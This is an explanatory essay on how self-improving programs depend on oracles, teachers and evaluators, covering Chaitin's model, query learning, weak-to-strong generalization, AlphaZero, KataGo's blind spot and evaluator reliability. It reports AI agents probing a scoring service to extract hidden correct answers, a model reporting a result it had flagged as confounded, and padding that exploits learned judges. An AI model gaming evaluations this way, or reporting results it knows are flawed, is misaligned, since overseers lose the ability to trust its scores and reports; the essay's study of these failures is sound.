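The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2010) showed in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* how much an oracle could help a chain of programs. His model contains a single "organism", a program that takes no input and outputs a whole number. The larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is also a program, which takes the current organism and outputs a new one. The model picks mutations at random, and each extra bit of length halves a mutation's chance of being picked. If the new organism outputs a larger number, it replaces the old one.

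The goal in Chaitin's model is the busy beaver number BB(N), the largest number that any program of at most N bits can output. BB(N) grows faster than any computable function. Programs that run for an extremely long time before they output a huge number are hard to tell apart from programs that run forever and output nothing. Chaitin therefore gives his model an oracle that rejects new organisms that never halt, and mutations that would run forever without producing an organism.

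He then estimated how many mutations it takes to reach a fitness of about BB(N) in three ways:

| Method | How the number of mutations grows | For N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search, which starts from scratch at every attempt | 2^N | About a million |
| Random mutations that build on earlier gains | About N² | About 400 |
| Mutations that the designer chooses in the best order he knows | N | About 20 |

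These figures leave out constant factors, and the middle row also leaves out a factor that grows slowly with N. They show how the methods compare as N grows, not how many mutations a real run would take.

The two faster methods approximate a number called Ω, which is the probability that a program will halt if we choose its bits by tossing a coin. Anyone who knows the first N binary digits of Ω can find out which programs of up to N bits halt. To do so, we run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that have halted so far. Once the total reaches those N digits, no other program that short can halt, because it would push the total above Ω. We can then pick the largest number that the halted programs have output.

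Suppose Ω begins 0.101 in binary. Each organism contains an estimate of Ω and runs programs until the total reaches that estimate. It then outputs how many programs it had to count. In simplified form, the chosen mutations work as follows:

1. The first organism's estimate is 0. A mutation adds 1/2, which makes it 0.1 in binary. This is below Ω, so the new organism eventually halts and names a larger number. The oracle accepts it.
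2. The next mutation adds 1/4, which makes the estimate 0.11. This is above Ω, so the new organism would wait forever for a total that never comes. The oracle discards it.
3. The next mutation adds 1/8 to the last accepted estimate, which makes it 0.101. The oracle accepts this organism.

The oracle's answers (yes, no, yes) are the first three digits of Ω (1, 0, 1). When mutations arrive at random, the one that adds 1/2^*k* appears roughly once in every *k* attempts, so getting the first N of them in the right order takes about N² attempts. Blind search has the same oracle but uses it inefficiently, because it does not build on organisms that are only partly right.

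The model shows how much faster evolution can be when it builds on partial success, but not that a program could improve this way alone. Chaitin points out that evolution can reach BB(N) only because of the oracle, though each use yields only one bit. The oracle's answers come from outside the program, so the Kolmogorov bound on closed chains doesn't apply. A real system would have to replace the oracle with a time limit, which would also discard some slow programs that would have named enormous numbers.

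An evaluator can also do the hard part of finding the best program when there is no oracle. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) considers a system that has to find the best program in a finite collection, where each program proposes others from the collection with fixed probabilities. A program's score is the average number of proposals needed to reach the best program from it, and the system switches to any proposed program with a lower score.

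In Wang's example there are four programs, and Program 1 is the best. Program 3 proposes all four equally often, so if it keeps proposing programs until Program 1 comes up, it needs four proposals on average. Program 2 proposes Program 1 three times out of four, so it needs only 1⅓. If Program 3 hands over to Program 2 whenever Program 2 comes up, the average falls from four to 2⅔. Program 2 is useful because it is a better improver than Program 3, even though it is not the target.

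In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the collection added about the same number of steps. The system could find the best program this quickly because it used scores that Wang had calculated in advance by starting from that program and working backwards. Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores takes longer than trying every program.

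### Learning by asking questions

A program can't work out every fact by computing, as the example of the covered coin showed. Lu imagines a person who privately chooses one of two goals for a program. One truthful message is enough to reveal the choice, and the program can then pursue the goal without asking again. The program needs that person's message only if it has no other way to learn the choice.

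Most things take more than one message to learn, and the number depends on what kinds of question the teacher can answer. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates this with the example of learning which of two poker hands wins. In a membership query, the learner asks about a single case, such as whether this hand beats that one. In an equivalence query, it proposes a whole rule and asks whether the rule is right. If not, the teacher gives a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong. For example, if the learner proposes that a hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, the teacher might reply that a pair of twos loses to a pair of jacks.

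Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. Suppose an alarm has 40 switches and 21 secret combinations, and sounds whenever all the switches in at least one combination are on. Angluin's method can find all the combinations with at most 22 equivalence queries, which propose a rule and get a counterexample if it is wrong, and 840 membership queries, which ask whether a particular switch setting sounds the alarm. If the teacher answers every proposal with only "yes" or "no", any method that always finds the right rule needs at least 1,048,575 questions in the worst case. An evaluator that only passes or fails each attempt can therefore be much less informative than a teacher that gives counterexamples.

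The number of questions also depends on what the learner may propose. Suppose it has to find a password of 20 binary digits. If it can only propose one password at a time, each wrong guess rules out one possibility, and the worst case again takes 1,048,575 questions. But if it can propose that no password works, the teacher has to reveal the password, because that is the only counterexample. More generally, a learner that may propose any rule can choose the one that agrees with the majority of the remaining candidates in every case. Each counterexample then rules out at least half of them, so about a million candidates require at most 20 questions.

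This relies on a teacher that can judge a whole rule. Angluin warned that human experts may not do this reliably, since someone who can easily judge one pair of poker hands may overlook a flaw in a long rule. She suggested testing the rule on random cases instead. If a rule is wrong in at least 2% of cases, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 149 independent random tests.

Passing such tests shows that the rule is probably approximately correct, but this may not be enough. Suppose we test a guessed password by asking, for random strings of 20 digits, whether each one is the password. A wrong guess will almost certainly pass, because it correctly labels nearly every string "not the password".

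### When can the teacher leave?

In Lu's main example, the learner has to discover a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number. The rule uses some of the number's last three binary digits, which are worth 4, 2 and 1. It gives 1 if an odd number of the digits it uses are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are eight such rules, one for each choice of digits, including none. The learner knows the eight rules but not which one is the teacher's.

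Suppose the teacher's rule uses the digits worth 2 and 1. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the digit worth 4 gives the same answers:

| Number | Last three binary digits | Rule using the digits worth 2 and 1 | Rule using only the digit worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

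The answers for 3 and 5 reduce the eight possible rules to two. Asking about 6 does not help, because under all eight rules the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5. If the learner asks about 1 instead, only one rule remains. The learner can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

Lu proves a general version for rules of this kind with any fixed number of digits. The learner can rewrite the part of itself that chooses questions and still never need more than the minimum number, as long as a fixed check replaces any question whose answer already follows from earlier answers.

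This guarantee assumes that the teacher is always right and that the learner knows which rules are possible. If the rule might also use a fourth digit, three answers aren't enough. For a simple family of rules, a short proof can show which questions are enough. But Lu proves that if the rules can be arbitrary programs, no program can find a sufficient set of questions for every collection of candidate rules.

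A learner may already have the right rule and still need an oracle to be certain of it. For example, it might be choosing between two candidates. One always answers 0. The other takes a number *t* and answers 1 if some program Q stops within *t* steps, and 0 otherwise. If Q runs forever, the candidates always agree, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. If Q stops after a billion steps, they differ, but only when *t* is at least a billion. A program that could always list enough tests to tell such candidates apart would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

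A learner can be guaranteed to reach the right answer without being able to determine when it has done so. For instance, a program can guess that another program, Q, runs forever and change its guess only if Q stops. It changes its guess at most once, and its final guess is always correct. But while Q is still running, the guessing program can't determine whether its current guess is final.

### Stopping too early

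In practice, people often stop training a program when its results stop changing. Lu compared this with other stopping rules in a simulation of 600 tasks, whose hidden rules could use 8, 12 or 16 binary digits. The aim was to remove the teacher once the learner was wrong about at most 2% of inputs. In one version, 90% of the inputs came from a restricted group that couldn't reveal the whole hidden rule, and the other 10% from the full range.

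| When the learner stopped asking | Teacher removed | Removed with more than 2% error | Average number of answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one answer per digit | 100% | 65.3% | 12 |
| After two answers per digit | 100% | 33.8% | 24 |
| When its predictions stopped changing | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 |
| After passing 252 new random tests in a row | 88% | 0% | 1,033 |
| When answers to random questions settled the whole rule | 76% | 0% | 29 |
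| After asking a known set of sufficient questions | 100% | 0% | 12 |

In trials where the teacher stayed, the learner had reached a limit on how many answers it could learn from. The third method removed the teacher if the learner's predictions for 128 sample inputs stayed the same at two checks in a row. In 193 of the 600 trials, it removed the teacher too early, while the learner was still wrong about roughly 5% of inputs. The learner's predictions had stopped changing because it had seen too few of the unusual inputs.

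Random testing avoided this mistake but needed about 86 times as many answers as the known set of questions. Lu notes that a better statistical method might need fewer. In this comparison, knowing in advance what kind of rule to look for greatly reduced the number of answers needed, and the designer supplied that knowledge.

It isn't always worth waiting for certainty before removing the teacher. When only 1% of inputs came from the full range, random testing removed the teacher in 91% of trials, and the learner was then wrong about only 0.3% of inputs on average. Waiting until random questions had settled the whole rule removed the teacher in fewer than 5% of trials. An occasional mistake may not matter in a spam filter, but it matters more in a program that judges its own successors, because they may inherit it.

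In another experiment, Lu tested whether a learner benefits from rewriting its own list of questions. The most common kinds of input changed halfway through. With 12-digit rules, the self-revising learner could then be certain about an average of 50% of inputs while it was still learning, compared with 9% for a learner that kept its old list. But a simple fixed method that chose each question from the current inputs reached 53% with far less computation.

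### Can a teacher know less than its pupil?

If a chain of programs keeps improving, its programs will eventually know more than any available teacher. A less capable teacher can still help when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, someone who could never find the prime factors of a 600-digit number can check two proposed factors instantly by multiplying them on a computer. But many tasks don't have such a simple check. If an AI writes a million lines of complicated code, a person may be unable to tell whether the code is safe.

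*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model can learn from a weaker teacher that often makes mistakes. The team, at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct answers. The weak teacher has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

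With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, an early language model, the much stronger GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. But the models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when they had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train AI systems to behave as people want.

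The team also tried a chain in which a small model taught a larger one, which then taught an even larger one. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. It helped only slightly with language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

The larger models in these experiments had already learned a great deal in pre-training, mostly from text that people wrote, and the teacher's labels helped to bring this knowledge out. The results therefore don't mean that a weak teacher can create a stronger pupil from nothing. The pupil is also likely to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited examples, training the pupil only to match the labels would make it copy the teacher perfectly and so be no better than the teacher.

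Later work supports this interpretation. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, a pupil can overtake its teacher if pre-training gives it a good enough start, but its progress then levels off at a limit set by the teacher's systematic errors. The method can also fail when the data differ from what the teacher trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the pupil ended up worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image distortion.

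AI agents have since found much better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about people's preferences. Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) described this in *Import AI 454* as automated research beating humans.

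The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. Their best method also worked for judging mathematics and computer code, but another worked for mathematics but not code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a much larger Claude model, they found no clear improvement.

The agents also had help beyond the weak teacher. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that held the correct answers. Sometimes they changed their answer to only one test question and checked whether the score went up. This amounts to a membership query, and it let them extract correct answers that the researchers had tried to hide. The methods were meant to train the pupil without any correct answers, but the agents found those methods by using scores based on correct answers.

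## How did programs master chess and Go without a human teacher?

The agents in that last experiment depended on a scoring service because only the researchers had the correct answers. Chess needs no such service, since a short program can apply the rules to determine who won any finished game. This allowed DeepMind's AlphaZero to teach itself chess.

Strong players and programmers spent decades refining the rules of thumb in earlier chess programs such as Stockfish. Nobody had found rules of thumb that worked well for Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from databases of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely through self-play, in which a program trains on games against copies of itself. AlphaZero then learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese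 chess) the same way.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) explain in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. For any position, the network outputs a list of probabilities, *p*, that shows how promising each legal move looks, and a number, *v*, that predicts the result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

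Training repeats five steps:

1. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high *p*, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't tried often. Whenever it reaches a new position, the network estimates *v*, which updates the average value of the moves that led there.
2. The search produces new probabilities, *π*, based on how often it explored each move. The program uses *π* to choose its move, and plays both sides this way.
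3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*.
4. The training code adjusts the weights to bring *v* closer to *z*, and *p* closer to *π*.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose White has three reasonable moves, and the network prefers to take a pawn. The search finds that this loses the queen three moves later, so it spends most of its time on a quiet rook move instead. With invented numbers, the probabilities might change like this:

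| Move | Network before the search (*p*) | After the search (*π*) | Network after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Move the rook | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Castle | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Step 4 reduces this error, apart from a small extra term that discourages large weights:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The sum covers all legal moves. In the example, the second part falls from 1.87 to 1.41 as the network shifts towards the rook move, and it would reach its minimum of 0.82 if *p* equalled *π*. If the network predicted 0.2 and White won, the first part would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training would also raise the prediction.

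The next time a similar position comes up, the search will look at the rook move sooner and can use the time saved to look further ahead. Silver and colleagues show a real search from a game against Stockfish. AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to the square c6, but after more searching it advanced a different pawn to d5.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it can look ahead using the exact rules, and later positions are often easier to judge. At checkmate, the rules determine the result. Once the network can recognise positions a move or two from checkmate, the search can use the network's estimates of them to judge earlier positions, so accurate knowledge can spread backwards from the end of the game.

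### A small chain of successors

Each version of the network plays the games that train the next one. In AlphaGo Zero, the new version played the best version so far after each round of training, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero skips this test and always uses the latest weights.

A better network makes the search better, which gives the next network better moves to learn from. Each version is therefore better at producing successors, so AlphaZero meets the looser definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires only that a change alter how the system produces the next improvement. It doesn't meet the stricter definition of Pu and colleagues, because people wrote the search method and the training rule, and neither changes however long AlphaZero plays.

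Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess training consisted of 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, or nearly three billion positions. A person who studied one position per second without sleeping would need about 90 years to see that many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games, so a single chip would have needed about five years for chess.

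Once fully trained, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Each side had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. The same team's earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), had reported 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games, but with only a minute per move. The later match is better evidence because it had more games and used tournament time limits. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves.

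AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so their computing power is hard to compare exactly.

AlphaZero rediscovered the most common human openings during training but also found ideas that contradict human teaching. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu says the program sometimes moves its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory, yet stays in control. A program that only imitated people would be unlikely to play this way.

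### How the rules replace a teacher

Four properties of chess make this possible. First, its rules are complete and exact, so a program can work out every legal move and the position that follows, which lets it simulate the game without approximation.

Simulation is also fast and almost free. AlphaZero could lose millions of games while it learned, at no cost except computing time.

Every game has a clear result, and even random moves sometimes end in checkmate, so AlphaZero could start learning from wins and losses without any knowledge of strategy.

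Finally, self-play provides an opponent at the right level. A player who loses every game, or wins with almost any move, has trouble telling good moves from bad ones. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so it improves as the program does. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) tested this effect in a card game. With one learning method, a program that trained against itself won 32.5% of its games against a fixed opponent called Smart, while a program that trained only against Smart won 29.9%. The difference is small, but it shows that a program can do well against an opponent without training against it.

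The rules act as AlphaZero's oracle because they always correctly determine whether a move is legal, whether the game is over, and who won. Unlike Turing's oracle, they provide only answers that a short program could compute. The rules don't directly specify the best move, so AlphaZero has to work that out through search and training.

AlphaZero runs in a closed loop but has a complete definition of success, like the version of W that started with the full definition of sorting. It can't score well by a trick that misses the point of chess, because the rules define winning. But if the programmers had made a mistake in the code for castling, AlphaZero would have mastered a slightly different game, and nothing in its training would have revealed the error.

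AlphaZero had other kinds of human help. People designed the network and the search, and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also trained a separate network for each game, so the one that mastered chess can't play Go.

### Three conditions for improving in a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, generalises from cases like this. He imagines an observer who judges an agent's performance from outside a closed system but can't pass any information into it. The agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a score. Schaul argues that it can master any desired ability if three conditions hold:

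- **Feedback:** the score must tell the agent enough to learn from, and it must stay in line with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience must include enough of the situations the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent must have enough capacity, computing power and time.

Good feedback can't make up for poor coverage. A score may rank the best move above all others, but that doesn't help an agent that never tries the move. Schaul expects scale to matter less in the long run, because computing power keeps growing.

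AlphaZero meets the first condition. The final result matches what its designers wanted, and the search adds more detailed feedback on every move. AlphaZero also meets the third condition, because it had 5,000 chips and a network large enough to beat the best programs.

Coverage is harder to judge. AlphaZero adds some randomness to its choices to vary its play, but it can visit only a tiny fraction of all positions, of which chess has around 10^47, according to *Learning to Play*. The network has to generalise from the positions that came up in its own games, and those depend on how it already plays. Nobody can say in advance how much experience is broad enough. In Go, it took researchers years to notice that a superhuman program hadn't had enough.

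### The blind spot of a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own side's moves. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

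Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. When the researchers forbade early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack on this protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

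The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which would take a powerful home computer over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. But the adversary was a poor Go player and lost even to human amateurs.

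People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it a huge head start of nine extra stones. In ordinary play, even the best human needs extra stones to beat KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage. Before the match, he had said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

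KataGo's developer gave a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings of this kind are rare in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns about other large groups doesn't carry over well. The rules would have scored every captured ring correctly, but KataGo hardly ever played a game that contained one.

### Attempts to repair it

To supply the missing experience, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

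Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the old type was to blame. Each defended program lost many games to an adversary trained specifically to beat it:

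| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The new rings look much like the old ones to a person and are no harder to defend against. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. It gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions prevented it from recovering. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

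The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Another adversary, trained from an early starting point against the version that had been through nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger collection of attacks might solve the problem. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the old type of network wasn't the cause, and they consider self-play a likely cause. Training only against opponents that play the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

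*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a more successful design, which mixes the two types of network. The design cut an adversary's success rate from about 70% to 24%, but it may not protect as well against other adversaries. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known flaws of programs like AlphaZero.

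The rules of Go already imply that a ring can be captured, and the adversary worked out how using only those rules and a copy of KataGo, both of which KataGo's developers also had. A closed loop could therefore include its own adversary. The nine-round experiment was such a loop, and it repaired many weaknesses but kept finding new ones.

### When beating your predecessor isn't progress

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. These results form a cycle, so it makes no sense to ask which player is strongest. A single rating for each player can't describe the results either, because every player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle.

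Rock-paper-scissors shows how a chain of successors can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the first program always plays rock. A successor trained to beat it will always play paper, the next will play scissors, and the one after that will play rock again. Each successor wins every game against its predecessor, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, even though the fourth program is identical to the first.

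Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that real games have fewer cycles among highly skilled players. Their result doesn't refute this, because the adversary isn't skilled in general. But it shows that a program can be far stronger than any human and still be part of a cycle.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary self-play is known to produce programs that adapt too closely to one opponent and forget how to beat older ones. One remedy is to train against a collection of earlier versions as well as the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that faces all three moves equally often gains nothing by switching from one to another. Choosing past opponents at random wastes time on those that are too weak or too strong, so newer methods favour the more challenging ones.

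In the card-game experiment, however, programs that trained against their own earlier versions did slightly worse than those that trained against the current one, at least with limited training. A collection of past opponents also can't prepare a program for a strategy that none of them has used. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary still found a ring that worked.

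## Why is feedback harder to get outside games?

KataGo's developers could study its blind spot without much expense, because a lost game used only some computing time. Outside games, feedback is often slow, expensive or open to dispute.

### What real problems lack

Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but people often disagree about the goal of ordinary work. Suppose a city wants a better bus timetable without buying more buses. One proposal runs a bus every five minutes on the main roads and drops two village routes. Commuters would call this an improvement but villagers wouldn't, and no program can settle the matter until someone decides how much each journey counts. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals can shift during a project and people may still disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

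A chess program can also work out exactly what follows from any move. Nobody can simulate a hospital that precisely, so developers rely on records of past patients. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how the tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. A program that improved itself against imperfect tests like these could keep raising its score without finding more sick patients.

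Testing a drug on people is more reliable, but clinical trials take years. If each trial took five years, a program that needed each result before designing the next drug would get 20 results in a century. AlphaZero finished its chess training in about nine hours. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. That would again require a good enough simulator.

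Even a quick, clear result may not show which decision caused it. Suppose a chain of shops sets each shop's advertising budget at 5% of last month's sales. A shop that sold $200,000 spends $10,000 on advertising, and one that sold $40,000 spends $2,000. If each shop's sales stay the same this month, the first shop will have spent five times as much on advertising and sold five times as much, even if the adverts did nothing. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave AI models data from a policy like this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem in a note in its code but still reported that advertising returned about 1,100%.

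The chain could find out by setting some budgets at random for a few months. Other decisions allow no second attempt. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of structural calculations that look fine until the building collapses in the first storm. An engineer can't learn from millions of collapsed buildings the way AlphaZero learned from millions of lost games.

Finally, a measure may become a worse guide to quality once a program tries to maximise it. Language models that mark other models' answers tend to favour longer ones. In ordinary writing, length may be a fair clue to quality, because careful people often explain more. But a program trained to get high marks from such a model can add padding. Chen and colleagues cite research on training against learned scores like these, in which true quality rises at first and then falls if the training goes on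 long enough. Chess avoids this problem because winning is the goal itself.

### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far we can rely on them. They put program tests and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) on the same level, but the table lists the two separately because they miss different things.

| Evaluator | Example | What it can miss |
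|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A program confirms every step of a proof | Whether the proved statement is the one people meant |
| Program tests | W's thousand lists | Faults that appear only in untested cases |
| Measured performance | A benchmark score, or a shop's sales | Qualities that nobody measured, and the effects of luck |
| Learned judge | A language model marks an essay | Errors the judge can't recognise, and tricks that exploit its preferences |
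| A system's opinion of itself | A model reports how confident it is | Mistakes the model is confident about |

A program that accepts only changes a proof checker has approved will never accept a false improvement in the property it proves, however long it runs. But people can state few tasks exactly enough for a proof. A model can rate its own work on any task, although that rating is the least reliable evaluator in the table. Learned judges fall between the two. Chen and colleagues report that these judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but also favour their own writing and change their verdicts depending on which answer comes first.

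In the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, systems with more reliable evaluators generally showed stronger self-improvement. They describe this as a pattern they observed rather than a measured law.

An evaluator can also mark each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This helps locate the decision that caused a failure, and it catches right answers reached by a lucky guess. It also takes more work, and in the best-known early study people had to mark the steps by hand.

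METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a graph of how long a software task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differed from real work: a program scored every task, no task involved other agents, and few tasks penalized mistakes. The graph therefore mostly shows progress on tasks where feedback is good.

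### Mathematics: the best case

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A program can then make any number of attempts and quickly check whether each one is valid.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a known estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading.

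Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof the next day, using several independent proof checkers. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

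A proof checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, for example if someone weakens a definition by mistake. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* explains that the Lean communities therefore checked separately that the files stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly and that the proof ended in that statement. Someone who understands the problem has to check this, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

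The checker can verify a proof whether or not anyone understands it. Alpöge said he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. According to menow.fr, he now wants to understand the argument better and simplify it so other researchers can use its ideas.

Clean feedback therefore helps even with work that defeated the best mathematicians for generations. But it also helped that mathematicians had already identified the Riemann hypothesis as worth solving. According to Mint, it is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each.

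### Forecasting: clean answers that arrive late

A forecasting question such as "Will this company release a new model by 30 June?" has an answer that everyone can accept, but nobody can check it until the date arrives. A single result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good.

Scoring rules deal with this by averaging over many questions. One common rule counts the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast, and squares the difference. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%:

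- A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21.
- A forecast of 100% scores 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.30.

Honest forecasts get the best score on average, so the score remains a valid measure even when forecasters try hard to optimise it. A prize for first place can undermine this, because extreme forecasts have a better chance of getting a very good score through luck.

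A program that learns from its scores on forecasting questions still has to wait for the answers. People also choose these questions partly because the answers will be clear, whereas most decisions in business or research have no date on which everyone will agree who was right.

### Which question is worth asking?

A researcher has to choose a question before there is any result to check. Part of this choice is deciding whether a proposed experiment could answer the question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge this.

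They started from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and used an AI model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. They kept 1,099 proposals on which the conference's reviewers had broadly agreed. The reviewers had rated the methods of 641 as sound and those of 458 as weak. Twelve AI models then judged the same proposals with two different prompts:

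| Prompt | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict: reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% |

Based on these averages, weak proposals would make up about 37% of those approved with the ordinary prompt, only slightly less than their 42% share of the whole set. The strict prompt would lower the share among approved proposals to about 28%, but with it the models rejected nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

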